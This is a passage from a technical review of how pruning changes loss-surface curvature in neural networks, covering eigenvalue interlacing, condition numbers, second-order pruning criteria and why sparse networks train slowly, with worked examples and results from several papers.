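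(1 − ημ₀)(1 − ημ₁)…(1 − ημₜ₋₁).

The starting curvature appears in the first factor, and it has a lasting influence if μ changes slowly. This reply is fairly weak because it depends on the curvature staying similar. When μ₀ is small, the first factor is close to 1 whatever happens later. The reply also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of a real network.

Whether the curvature stays similar depends on the network. Zhao and colleagues tracked a three-layer linear network with 500 hidden units per layer for 5,000 epochs, and κ stayed between 6 and 12. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) gives a reason to expect this in very wide networks: the outputs of these networks are so nearly linear in the weights that the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ stays above a positive constant throughout a region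 around the starting point. This bound is less assured in narrower networks. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* found that large isolated eigenvalues appeared rapidly during training in networks without batch normalisation, so the λmax in the initial ratio was soon out of date.

Even an up-to-date κ can overestimate training time. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.0001 and the error is 1 along both eigenvectors. The steep direction contributes 0.5 to the loss and the flat one 0.00005. Once the weights have converged along the steep direction, the loss has fallen about ten-thousandfold, although the weights have hardly moved along the flat one. κ predicts how long the weights take to converge along the flattest direction, which can be long after the loss is low enough for any practical purpose.

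For a pruned network, then, κ at initialisation is better evidence about the relative difficulty of the first steps than about the number of steps to a good solution. In their pruning experiments, Zhao and colleagues tracked κ throughout training at several sparsities.

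## What happens to curvature at the moment weights are removed

Pruning changes the Hessian in two ways. The removed weights can no longer move, so their rows and columns drop out of the matrix. Setting those weights to zero also takes the network to a different point on the loss surface, where the remaining entries may have new values. Deleting rows and columns cannot raise λmax, but moving to a new point can raise or lower it. In the best measurements so far, the move matters more as the network gets sparser.

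### Deleting rows and columns

If the remaining entries of the Hessian H stay fixed, pruning cannot raise its top eigenvalue, λmax. This is because λmax is the largest value of vᵀHv over all vectors v of length 1, and pruning restricts v to vectors that are zero at every removed weight.

Cauchy's interlacing theorem extends this to every eigenvalue. If a symmetric matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃, and deleting one row and the matching column leaves μ₁ ≥ μ₂, then

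λ₁ ≥ μ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ μ₂ ≥ λ₃.

In larger matrices, each new eigenvalue also lies between two neighbouring old ones. Deleting r rows and columns gives the looser bound λᵢ ≥ μᵢ ≥ λᵢ₊ᵣ.

If all the eigenvalues are positive, the ordinary condition number cannot rise either, because deleting a weight cannot raise the largest eigenvalue or lower the smallest. The pseudo-condition number can rise, because deleting a weight can turn a zero eigenvalue into a small positive one, which then becomes the denominator.

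Interlacing puts a weak limit on how far λmax can fall. Pruning a ResNet-18 to 95% sparsity removes about 11.1 million weights, so the theorem only guarantees that the new λmax is at least as large as the old eigenvalue about that many places down the list. When H has no negative eigenvalues, a better lower bound is the old λmax times the fraction of the top eigenvector's squared length that lies on the kept weights. For example, a mask that keeps 80% of that squared length keeps at least 80% of λmax, however few weights remain.

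### Which weight goes matters

The earlier calculations removed w₃ from the running example. Removing w₁ instead leaves the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]], with very different results. (Removing w₂ gives the same eigenvalues as removing w₃.)

| | Dense | Without w₃ | Without w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero eigenvalues | 3, 1 | 2.618, 0.382 | 1, 1 |
| Trace | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Pseudo-condition number | 3 | 6.85 | 1 |
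| Learning-rate limit, 2/λmax | 0.67 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Steps to cut the error a thousandfold, at the best learning rate | 10 | 24 | 1 |

The network without w₃ converges more slowly than the dense one, but it looks easier to train if only λmax or the trace is reported. If the learning rate stayed at 0.5, the best value for the dense network, the network without w₃ would take 33 steps to achieve the thousandfold reduction.

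The difference comes from whether the predictions share a weight. Without w₃, the first prediction is w₁ + w₂ and the second is w₁, so correcting one changes the other. Without w₁, each prediction depends on a different weight, and a single step at η = 1 corrects both.

The eigenvalues also satisfy the limits above. After w₃ is removed, the old and new eigenvalues interlace as 3 ≥ 2.618 ≥ 1 ≥ 0.382 ≥ 0. The original top eigenvector is (2, 1, 1), with a squared length of 6. Removing w₃ keeps 5/6 of that, so λmax must be at least 3 × 5/6 = 2.5. Removing w₁ keeps only 2/6, which gives a lower limit of 1, equal to the value in the table.

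### Moving to a new point

The running example has the same Hessian everywhere, so we use a classifier with two weights to show how moving through weight space changes the curvature. Let its output be f = w₁ + w₂ and its loss on a single example be log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the cross-entropy when the correct answer is "yes". If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, the curvature of the loss with respect to f is p(1 − p), and λmax is 2p(1 − p).

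With weights of 3 and 2, f is 5, p is 0.993 and λmax is 0.0133. Deleting the row and column for w₂ from the Hessian would by itself halve λmax to 0.0066. But setting w₂ to zero also lowers f to 3 and p to 0.953, which makes p(1 − p) 6.8 times as large, so λmax rises to 0.045, 3.4 times its original value. The pruned classifier's output is still correct, but its confidence is lower, and cross-entropy loss has higher curvature at lower confidence. The same effect can occur in any classifier that is trained to near-certainty and loses confidence when pruned.

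Removing weights can also make curvature fall to zero. In a network whose output is the product ab of two weights, with squared loss ½(ab − y)², the curvature along a is b². Removing b makes both this curvature and the gradient along a zero, so training can no longer change a. A very low λmax just after pruning may therefore mean that pruning has blocked a path through the network.

*Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks* (Bair, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measured λmax in ResNet-50, a large image classifier, before and after removing whole channels (groups of weights that each compute one feature).

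| Training method | Before pruning | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 35.91 | 93.82 | 8.17 |
| AdaSAP | 25.23 | 16.79 | 7.66 |

At each training step, AdaSAP shifts the weights of every channel in the direction that most increases the loss, then updates the network with the gradient from the shifted position. The shift is larger for channels with low importance scores. This steers the channels most likely to be pruned into flatter regions of the loss surface before they are removed.

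Deletion cannot explain the 2.6-fold rise under SGD, so the rise must come from the change in the weights. The table doesn't isolate the moment of removal, though, because AdaSAP removes a few channels at a time and trains between cuts. Bair and colleagues call these measurements limited.

### Ten rounds of pruning in ResNet-20

The most detailed record comes from Saleem and colleagues, who pruned ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in ten rounds of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), each time removing 20% of the remaining weights and rewinding the rest to their values at training step 2,000. At each stage, they summed the logarithms of the 100 largest positive Hessian eigenvalues. The full sequence here combines two of their tables, and the last column is the geometric mean of the 100 eigenvalues just after pruning divided by its value just before.

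| Round | Before pruning | Just after pruning | After retraining | Ratio at pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 415.4 | 409.2 | 407.4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 407.4 | 402.7 | 399.7 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 399.7 | 400.9 | 386.9 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 386.9 | 392.8 | 375.6 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 375.6 | 418.0 | 372.8 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 372.8 | 420.4 | 373.5 | 1.61 |
| 7 | 373.5 | 446.8 | 375.4 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 375.4 | 432.5 | 382.1 | 1.77 |
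| 9 | 382.1 | 488.0 | 394.2 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 394.2 | 525.6 | 408.8 | 3.72 |

At first, pruning slightly lowers the curvature. By the tenth round, the same 20% cut nearly quadruples the geometric mean, and retraining then brings it down by about 70%.

Each ratio is exp(Δ/100), where Δ is the change in the sum. This assumes natural logarithms. The paper doesn't give the base, but the assumption is fairly safe. With natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the dense network's 100 largest eigenvalues is about 64, while with base 10 it would be about 14,000. Training ended at a learning rate of 0.001 with momentum of 0.9, for which the full-batch limit on λmax is 3,800, and a typical eigenvalue far above that limit is hard to believe. In base 10, the first and last ratios would be 0.87 and 21, so the pattern would be the same but steeper.

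Including the removed weights in the Hessian also changes the result. For the network at the end of round one, Saleem and colleagues found a sum of 418.0 with the weights that round one had removed and 407.4 without them. The table reports 407.4, so it describes masked Hessians.

That comparison also measures the effect of deletion alone, because the weights are identical in both cases. The geometric mean falls by 10%, and by 15–17% in each later round. All ten falls agree with interlacing, by which removing rows and columns from the Hessian cannot raise any of the 100 eigenvalues.

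Interlacing means that moving to the new point must have raised the geometric mean at least 3.7-fold in round ten. If deleting weights had about the same effect just after pruning as it did after retraining, the move raised the geometric mean about 4.5-fold in round ten and about 5% in round one. The small drop in round one may then come entirely from having fewer weights, without the loss becoming any flatter along those that remain.

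VGG-16, pruned by 40% per round, behaved similarly. The geometric mean fell by 8% at the first pruning and rose by 9% at the sixth. For both networks, the paper reports one value per stage, computed from the Hessian on a random fraction of the training images, and does not report the spread across runs. The geometric mean of 100 eigenvalues can also change by a different factor than λmax, so a ratio of 3.7 can't be used directly in the formula for the learning-rate limit.

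As a check, they measured how far the weights could move in 500 random directions before the training loss reached a cut-off. In round ten, the average distance was 0.183 just after pruning and 0.232 after retraining. These distances are weaker evidence than the eigenvalues because the retrained network started at a lower loss, which left more room for the loss to rise. The cut-off was 1.0, set at twice the higher of the two starting losses. Taken at face value, that implies a loss of about 0.5 for the newly pruned network, while the cut-off in a related test implies 0.05 or less for the retrained one. On a quadratic loss with the same curvature in both places, this difference alone would make the retrained network's distance about 1.4 times as long, but the observed ratio was only 1.27.

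In the space of all the weights, the network from the end of round one is slightly sharper than the dense solution (418.0 against 415.4), but in the pruned space it is slightly flatter (407.4 against 409.2). Saleem and colleagues argue from this that SGD tends to miss such sparse solutions in the dense network because the loss curves steeply along weights that happen to be zero, and that pruning exposes the solutions by removing those directions. The gaps in round one are small, but in ResNet-20 the order reverses between the two spaces in every round. The first round of VGG-16 is an exception, because the sparser solution is already slightly flatter in the space of all the weights.

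### One large cut, and a random restart

Ten rounds of pruning, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, leave 10.7% of the original weights. Saleem and colleagues also reached this sparsity in a single cut, then rewound and retrained the network. The resulting network had larger top eigenvalues and worse accuracy than the one pruned over ten rounds. Their explanation is that every cut raises the loss and the curvature, and retraining then searches for a better solution near the damaged network. A large cut leaves a worse starting point for this search than a small one does.

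This fits the table, where the jumps grow as the network gets sparser, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. It compares networks after retraining and gives no curvature value between the single cut and the retraining. The two networks also have different masks, and the iterative one went through many more training runs.

Their test with random weights gives a cleaner comparison because the rows and columns of the Hessian stay the same and only the values of the weights differ. They kept the final mask from iterative pruning, replaced the remaining weights with new random values, and retrained. In VGG-16, after twelve rounds that left about 0.2% of the weights, the sum of logarithms was 442.2 with the random restart and 390.0 with rewinding, which made the geometric mean 1.7 times as large with the random restart. ResNet-20 also ended up sharper after a random restart, and the training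 loss rose to a clear barrier along the straight line between this network and the one from round nine. The mask alone is therefore not enough to predict the curvature.

The choice of mask also affects curvature. In ResNet-20, making the single large cut at random instead of by magnitude led to even larger top eigenvalues after retraining.

### When removing small weights is safe

The second-order expansion of the loss also gives an estimate of the damage from a cut, which is a step δ equal to −w at the removed weights and zero elsewhere. At a minimum,

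rise in loss ≈ ½δᵀHδ = ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ,

where the sum covers only the removed weights. (Some pruning papers leave out the ½, which changes the size of the estimate but not the ranking of the weights.) For a single weight, the estimate is ½Hⱼⱼwⱼ². A small weight is therefore safe to remove if the curvature along it is not too large.

Optimal Brain Damage, the method of Le Cun, Denker and Solla, ranks weights by this estimate instead of by size alone. To see why the two rankings can differ, suppose the minimum in the running example is at (0.6, 0.8, 0.7). Removing w₁, w₂ or w₃ then raises the loss by 0.36, 0.32 or 0.245, respectively. Magnitude pruning would remove w₁ because it is the smallest, but this raises the loss most because the curvature along w₁ is twice as high as along the other two. The immediate rise in loss is separate from the difficulty of retraining, however. Removing w₁ also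 leaves a condition number of 1, so the network can recover in one step.

Weights also interact. As the earlier example of removing w₁ and w₂ together showed, the damage depends on whether their effects add up or partly cancel. Optimal Brain Damage ignores such interactions by treating the Hessian as diagonal. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) objects to this simplification, and warns that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights because small ones can be necessary for low error. Its alternative, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the other weights to make up for each removal. The estimated cost is then

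wⱼ² / (2[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

Ranking weights by magnitude agrees with the second-order estimate when the Hessian H is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the loss curves equally in every direction. *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer* (Iurada, Occhiena and Tommasi, 2025) compares this assumption with a diagonal Hessian and with one that has a separate block for each layer, using pre-trained image models pruned to sparsities between 36% and 83%. In ResNet-50, the magnitude and block versions preserved accuracy well, while accuracy fell sooner with the diagonal version. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the diagonal and block versions were more reliable than magnitude.

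The diagonal version does worse than magnitude on ResNet-50, which is odd because it includes more information about the curvature. One possible reason is that Iurada and colleagues estimate the diagonal from squared gradients, which can be a poor substitute for second derivatives. The scores also rate each weight as if it were the only one removed, although pruning removes millions.

Removing many small weights at once can move the network a long way in parameter space. Setting a million weights of size 0.001 to zero moves it as far as setting a single weight of size 1 to zero, because the squared length of the step is 1 in both cases. Whether the removal is safe depends mainly on how much of that step lies along high-curvature directions.

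The estimate also assumes that the Hessian stays the same from the old weights to the pruned ones. The ResNet-20 results offer a rough test of this. In the first four rounds, the geometric mean of the top eigenvalues changed by 6% or less, so a fixed Hessian may be a reasonable approximation. From round five onwards, the mean rose by at least half, so a damage estimate from the unpruned network uses curvatures well below those at the end of the step.

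### Flat directions that pruning cannot use directly

Flat directions usually mix many weights, so setting some weights to zero rarely moves the network along one. In the running example, setting w₃ to zero from (0.6, 0.8, 0.7) raises the loss by 0.245. But adding 0.7 times the flat direction (1, −1, −1) gives (1.3, 0.1, 0), which makes the same predictions without w₃. Removing w₃ therefore doesn't raise the loss if the other two weights change with it.

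*Directional Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Chao, Xing and colleagues, 2020) builds a pruning method on this idea. The method projects the vector of the weights' signs onto the flat directions and compares the sign of each entry with the original. A weight can shrink towards zero if the two signs agree, and should grow to compensate if they disagree. In the running example, the signs are (1, 1, 1) and the projection is (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so w₁ grows while w₂ and w₃ shrink until w₃ reaches zero at (1.3, 0.1, 0).

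Finding the flat directions of a large network would take far too much computation. Chao and colleagues instead use a training algorithm that gradually pushes weights to zero, and they prove that it approximates the same result when the learning rate is small. On ImageNet, the algorithm trained a ResNet-50 to 73% test accuracy with only 8% of the weights non-zero and no separate retraining. Contrary to the theorem, the number of non-zero weights rose gradually late in training. Chao and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too large.

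Matveev and colleagues measured how much redundancy ordinary pruning misses. They trained "student" networks of different widths to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, and counted how many of the steepest directions they needed to recover a student's performance. Each new neuron added 21 weights, but required 10.8 more directions while the student was narrower than the teacher and only 1.7 more once it was at least as wide. The number of weights that one-shot pruning had to keep still kept growing with width, whether they ranked weights by magnitude or by Optimal Brain Damage, or removed whole neurons.

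The extra neurons added mostly flat directions, but each direction mixed weights from across the network, so no individual weight or neuron was clearly useless. This comparison used pruned networks without retraining. Refitting just the output layer closed much of the gap, as one would expect if the remaining weights only needed to compensate for those removed.

### Large weights and the top eigenvectors

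Magnitude pruning would be safest if the steep directions involved only the large weights. Fernandez and colleagues tested this with a measure called overlap. They took the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, calculated the share of each one's squared length that lies on the k largest weights, and averaged the shares. An overlap of 1 means that these weights and eigenvectors span the same space. Choosing k of the D weights at random gives an overlap of k/D on average.

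The overlap between the k largest weights and the top Hessian eigenvectors was above chance in all four networks. It was furthest above chance in the largest network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, where it passed 1,000 times chance for small k. The absolute values are still small. With k = 100, chance is 100 out of 11.7 million, so even 1,000 times chance would be an overlap of less than 1%, and most of each top eigenvector would still lie on weights outside the largest 100.

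This is hard to apply to pruning for two reasons. First, the comparison always uses as many weights as eigenvectors, and for the ResNet-18 it used at most 1,500. A mask that kept only 1,500 weights would have a sparsity of 99.99%, far beyond normal use. Second, the ResNet-18 measurements come from its first pass through the data, when its test accuracy was about 17%, whereas magnitude pruning usually follows full training. The small digit classifier is closer to a normal case because it was trained to convergence and the comparison used 350 of its 7,030 weights, which corresponds to 95% sparsity. Its overlap peaked soon after initialisation and then declined, but stayed well above the 5% expected by chance.

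If larger weights also tend to hold more of the top eigenvector under the masks used in practice, removing small weights would disturb the steep directions less than removing the same number at random, so the loss would rise less. But the kept weights would also hold a larger share of the top eigenvector, and deletion alone can't reduce λmax below that share of its old value. Magnitude pruning would therefore lower λmax less than random pruning does, before accounting for any change in curvature from evaluating the Hessian at the new weights.

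## Curvature while a sparse network trains

Pruning at initialisation damages no trained weights, but the network then has to learn with only the weights that remain. Such networks usually train slowly, and several groups have studied the curvature of the loss to find out why.

### How curvature can slow training

On a quadratic loss, different changes in the eigenvalues can slow gradient descent in ways that look alike on a loss curve but need different remedies. The table lists the steps needed to cut the error a thousandfold when the running example's non-zero eigenvalues, 3 and 1, are altered. It gives the number of steps both at η = 0.5, the best learning rate for the original eigenvalues, and at the best rate for the altered ones.

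| Change | Eigenvalues | κ | Steps at η = 0.5 | Best learning rate | Steps at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| All curvature triples | 9, 3 | 3 | Diverges | 0.17 | 10 |
| All curvature falls a hundredfold | 0.03, 0.01 | 3 | About 1,380 | 50 | 10 |
| Only the flatter direction changes | 3, 0.1 | 30 | 135 | 0.65 | 104 |

Changing the learning rate fully compensates when all the Hessian eigenvalues grow or shrink by the same factor, but if the condition number rises, training stays slow even at the best rate. Results therefore depend heavily on whether an experiment tuned the learning rate for each sparsity or used the same one throughout.

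### Slow even after tuning

Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, tuned the learning rate and other settings for each combination of sparsity and batch size. They pruned with SNIP, which uses the gradient to estimate how much removing each weight would change the loss and keeps the weights with the largest effect. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN) on pictures of digits and clothes, and ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, at sparsities of 0, 50, 70 and 90% and batch sizes from 2 to 16,384. For each combination they ran training 100 times with different settings and recorded the fewest steps in which any run reached a fixed validation error.

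The networks with 90% sparsity typically needed two to four times as many steps as the dense ones, and the ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 4.5 across all experiments. A badly chosen learning rate can't explain much of this difference, since the learning rate for each network was tuned over 100 trials.

One advantage of sparse networks was that they could benefit from larger batches than dense ones. At every sparsity, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of training steps, then helped less and less. For the small CNN trained on digits with momentum, the halving continued up to a batch size of about 2,048 at 90% sparsity, but only up to about 512 in the dense network. The sparse network's disadvantage also tended to shrink as batches grew.

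### How quickly the gradient changes

Lee and colleagues attribute the slow training to a gradient that changes too quickly as the weights move. The usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, here written C. If the weights move a distance r, the gradient changes by at most Cr. To estimate C locally, they took a training step d from the current weights w, computed the gradient over the whole training set at ten points along the step, and kept the largest value of

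‖∇L(w + γd) − ∇L(w)‖ / ‖γd‖, for γ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.

They repeated this every 100 steps and averaged over training.

| Sparsity | Small CNN | ResNet-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 3.87 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 8.74 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 9.54 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 11.18 |

At 90% sparsity, the constant is about three times its dense value in both networks. In ResNet-8 it has already more than doubled at 50% sparsity, while in the small CNN most of the rise comes between 70% and 90%.

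For a short step, the ratio is ‖Hd‖/‖d‖. Like critical sharpness, it depends on the direction of the step and can be smaller than λmax. In the running example, a step along (1, 1, 0) gives 2.65 instead of 3. A threefold rise in the measured constant therefore doesn't prove that λmax tripled, because the steps may have lined up better with the directions of high curvature. The ratio also ignores the sign of the curvature, so strong downward curvature counts as much as strong upward curvature.

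Lee and colleagues don't specify whether the gradients in their measurement include the removed weights. In the running example without w₃, the same step gives 2.65 with the removed weight included and 2.55 without it, and the first value is higher than the masked λmax of 2.62. They also don't give the learning rates of the runs they measured. Since λmax can settle near 2/η, a sparse network that trained at a lower rate could have ended up with higher curvature for that reason alone.

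### From smoothness to a number of steps

To connect C with training time, Lee and colleagues start from a standard bound for SGD. With learning rate η and batch size B, the average squared length of the gradient over K steps is at most

ηCβ/B + Δ/(ηK),

where β bounds the variance of the gradient at a batch size of 1, and Δ is twice the gap between the starting loss and its lower limit. The first term comes from noise, and more steps don't reduce it. Setting the whole expression equal to a target ε and solving for K gives approximately

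K ≈ ΔCβ/(ε²B) + Δ/(ηε).

With small batches the first term dominates, so the number of steps is proportional to ΔCβ. Lee and colleagues measured all three factors for the small CNN at 0% and 90% sparsity. Δ barely changed, β fell from 197 to 107, and C rose 3.09-fold, so the product rose 1.67-fold (1.00 × 0.54 × 3.09). The product rose less than C because the sparse network's gradients were less noisy.

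A 1.67-fold increase is near the bottom of the observed range. The estimate is rough because it treats an upper bound as exact and assumes that the same validation error corresponds to the same ε in both networks. It also fits less well at large batch sizes, where the second term dominates. If the best learning rate is inversely proportional to C, that term rises 3.09-fold, so the disadvantage of sparse networks should grow with batch size, but in the experiments it tended to shrink. The shrinkage was clearest with momentum, which the bound doesn't cover, so the mismatch is more a reason for caution than a refutation.

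Lee and colleagues offer the range of workable learning rates as further evidence of higher curvature. For the small CNN trained on digits with plain SGD, this range was narrower at 90% sparsity than in the dense network. The bound requires the learning rate η to be at most about 1/C, so a larger C would lower the top of the range. But a run counted as successful only if it reached the target within a fixed number of steps, 40,000 in the digit experiments. At low learning rates, a network that trains slowly can exceed this limit without being unstable, so only the rates lost at the top of the range, where runs diverge, are evidence of higher curvature.

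Even if C did triple, the argument would be incomplete. Tripling all the curvature does not slow training once the learning rate is tuned, as the eigenvalues 9 and 3 show. A tuned sparse network can be slow on a quadratic loss only if its small eigenvalues did not rise along with the large ones, and C does not measure the small ones.

### The condition number and the training loss

Zhao and colleagues removed the smallest initial weights in each layer of five networks (ResNet-20, ResNet-32, a small VGG, a feed-forward network and a small vision transformer). They trained each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at several sparsities and plotted the training loss beside κ, the pseudo-condition number of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one. In ResNet-20, their main example, removing weights slowed training and raised κ. They conclude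 that pruned networks are harder to train because they are worse conditioned.

Pruning may raise κ by shrinking the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ proportionally more than the largest. JJᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix, up to a constant factor. It is the sum of one term jjᵀ per weight, where j is the column of J that records how every output responds to that weight. These terms have no negative eigenvalues, so if the other columns stay the same, deleting a weight can lower the eigenvalues of JJᵀ but never raise them. Deleting w₃ from the running example lowers the larger eigenvalue by 13% and the smaller one by 62%, because w₃ was one of only two weights affecting the second prediction.

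A crude estimate of how sparsity affects κ treats the entries of the Jacobian J as independent random numbers. The width formula from the two-layer linear network then applies, with weights in place of hidden units and outputs in place of inputs. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and 1,000 images with 10 classes give 10,000 outputs. For these values, the formula gives a κ of about 2 for the dense network, 17 at 90% sparsity and 180 at 95%. Real Jacobians are far from random in this way, and their condition numbers are far larger, but the estimate suggests that κ can climb steeply as the number of kept weights approaches the number of outputs. κ also depends on the number of images used to measure it. With 100 images instead of 1,000, the estimate at 95% sparsity would be only 3.

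The experiment's main weakness is that Zhao and colleagues list one learning rate schedule per network, regardless of sparsity. ResNet-20, for example, trained at 0.1 and then at 0.01 after 91 epochs. If pruning also shrank all the curvature, that too would have slowed the sparse networks' training, but κ would not have reflected it. Repeating the runs with the learning rate tuned separately for each sparsity would show how much of the slowdown remains.

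The vision transformer is even weaker evidence because it was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. With Adam, training speed depends on the condition number of the preconditioned Hessian, which can be very different from that of the Hessian itself.

### The same eigenvalues seen from the outputs

JJᵀ is also called the neural tangent kernel. It describes how training changes the predictions rather than the weights. If r is the vector of prediction errors, a small step of gradient descent on the squared loss changes the predictions by about −ηJJᵀr. In the running example with η = 0.25, two equal errors shrink to a quarter in one step, while two opposite errors shrink only to three quarters. In extremely wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so its condition number at the start determines how long the slowest errors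 take to disappear. A heavily pruned network is far from the wide limit, so its kernel has to be measured again as it trains.

*NTK-SAP* (Wang, Li and Sun, 2023) prunes the weights whose removal would least change the trace of the neural tangent kernel. It estimates the trace by randomly perturbing the weights and measuring how much the outputs change. The method uses random noise as input and draws new random weights for each batch, so the mask depends more on the architecture than on any one initialization.

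Preserving the trace doesn't guarantee that the condition number κ stays the same, but Wang and colleagues expect small changes in the trace to leave the rest of the spectrum mostly intact. In ResNet-20 at 73.8% sparsity, their method kept the initial spectrum closer to the dense network's than competing methods did.

They also tracked the kernel during training at 98.2% sparsity, dividing each eigenvalue by the average of the smallest 10%, which is much less fragile than dividing by the single smallest. The most accurate networks came from NTK-SAP, magnitude pruning and GraSP, a method that tries to preserve the size of the gradient. All had relatively low condition numbers. With NTK-SAP and GraSP, the relative sizes of the eigenvalues also stayed almost constant throughout training.

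This comparison has an advantage over those of Lee and Zhao because every network has the same number of weights, but the networks still differ in where those weights are. At 98.2% sparsity, a ResNet-20 needs 3.8 million operations to process an image if it was pruned with SNIP, and 2.1 million if it was pruned with an iterative version of SNIP. Differences like this could affect accuracy by themselves. Wang and colleagues ranked the methods by test accuracy, not by training speed, and they suggest only that conditioning might explain the ranking.

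### When the signal fades

Pruning can also shrink the whole spectrum, for example from 3 and 1 to 0.03 and 0.01. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron, so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. If a random mask keeps 5% of the inputs and the remaining weights keep the variance they had in the dense network, each layer reduces the signal's variance to 5% of its previous value. After five layers, only about 3 parts in 10 million are left. The derivatives in J also shrink, and the eigenvalues of JJᵀ shrink in proportion to the squares of these derivatives.

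In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020), Evci, Ioannou and colleagues tested a simple correction that replaces n with the number of inputs each neuron keeps. They trained LeNet5 (a small digit classifier), as well as two larger networks on ImageNet.

| Network and sparsity | Test accuracy, dense initialisation | Test accuracy, corrected initialisation |
|---|---|---|
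| LeNet5, 95% | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| LeNet5, 98% | 11.35% | 90.0% |
| VGG16, 80% | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 70.6% | 70.6% |

The 63.0% is an average over runs that differed wildly, with a standard deviation of 42 points. The 11.35% is no better than guessing.

The columns differ only in the scale of the starting weights, so the experiment is good evidence that fading signals did much of the harm in LeNet5 and VGG16. The correction made no difference in ResNet-50 because batch normalisation already rescales the signals. The sparse ResNet-50 still falls six points short of the dense network's 76.8%, and something other than signal size must account for that gap.

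The networks of Zhao and colleagues probably lost less signal at a given sparsity, because magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights. They used PyTorch, which by default draws the initial weights of standard layers uniformly from a range centred on zero. Removing the smallest 90% of such weights leaves 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the sum of their squares, whereas random removal would leave 10%. The loss is still large in a network with many layers and no normalisation.

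The same problem can appear when pruning a trained network. In *Trainability Preserving Neural Pruning*, Wang and Fu (2022) pruned a seven-layer linear network that classifies digits. They measured the singular values of the Jacobian of its outputs with respect to its *inputs*, which show how much the network stretches or shrinks a signal. Pruning lowered their mean from 2.4987 to 0.0040. An existing method, which makes the weight matrices orthogonal after pruning, raised it to 1.0000. Their own method, TPP, adds a penalty before pruning that decorrelates the neurons or filters to be removed from those that stay, and it gave a mean of 3.4875.

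| Method | Accuracy after retraining, η = 0.01 | Accuracy after retraining, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91.36% | 90.54% |
| Orthogonal weights | 92.79% | 92.77% |
| TPP | 92.81% | 92.77% |

Without a repair, the lower learning rate reduces accuracy by 0.82 percentage points, but with either repair it makes almost no difference. We would expect this if pruning had shrunk the curvature, since a network with weak signals needs larger steps. This may also partly explain why Renda and colleagues got better results from rewinding the learning rate than from fine-tuning at a low one.

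The orthogonal repair doesn't carry over to ordinary image classifiers. When Wang and Fu removed 90% of the filters in each layer of ResNet-56, the repair lowered the final accuracy from 86.75% to 86.01%. TPP reached 89.63%. Signal propagation alone probably doesn't explain that gain, because TPP's penalties also prepare the network for the loss of those filters. In a separate test at the same pruning level, a network prepared this way still had 70.5% accuracy before any retraining, so it had less accuracy to recover.

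### Does poor curvature cause the slow training?

Sparsity also limits a network's capacity, so a sparse network may take longer to reach a given error because that error is close to the best it can do. Lottery ticket results are evidence against this being the whole explanation. Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one fixed mask at 80% sparsity. The network reached about 71% accuracy from random weights and 75.7% from weights saved early in the dense network's training. Since the mask was the same, the sparse network had the capacity to reach the higher accuracy, but training from random weights failed to get there.

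The lottery tickets also trained fast, and strong gradients can't be the reason, because Evci and colleagues found that the tickets' gradient flow was poor at the start and early in training. Gradient flow is the squared length of the gradient, and multiplying it by η gives the first-order estimate of how much one step lowers the loss. For the squared loss it equals rᵀJJᵀr, so it depends on both the kernel and the errors. In the running example, errors of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give a loss of 1, but the gradient flow is 6 for the first and 2 for the second.

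Lottery tickets seem to train better because of where they start. In LeNet5, the tickets began at an average distance of 13.6 from the solution found by pruning the trained dense network, compared with 17.5 for random weights. After training, the ResNet-50 tickets were 39 away from the corresponding solution, and the networks trained from random weights were 216 away. A good starting position can allow fast training even when conditioning is poor. For example, a quadratic loss with eigenvalues of 3 and 0.1 has κ = 30, but if the weights are displaced only along the steep direction, a single step at η = 1/3 reaches the minimum. Training time depends on both κ and how much of the initial error lies in flat directions, which the top eigenvalue, trace and condition number don't measure.

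The evidence is less clear for methods that change the mask during training. RigL periodically removes small weights and adds connections where the gradient is largest. This raises the gradient flow, and Evci and colleagues suggest that improving it early in training might be the key to training sparse networks. ResNet-50 reached 74.4% accuracy with RigL, about 3.8 points more than with a fixed mask. But they also tested an inverted version that adds the connections with the *smallest* gradients, and it still reached 73.8% without improving gradient flow. Adding connections at random gave about 72.9%. Most of the gain in ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from changing the connections during training, whichever ones are added. Which connections were added mattered more in LeNet5, where the inverted version averaged 92.7%, against about 98% for RigL.

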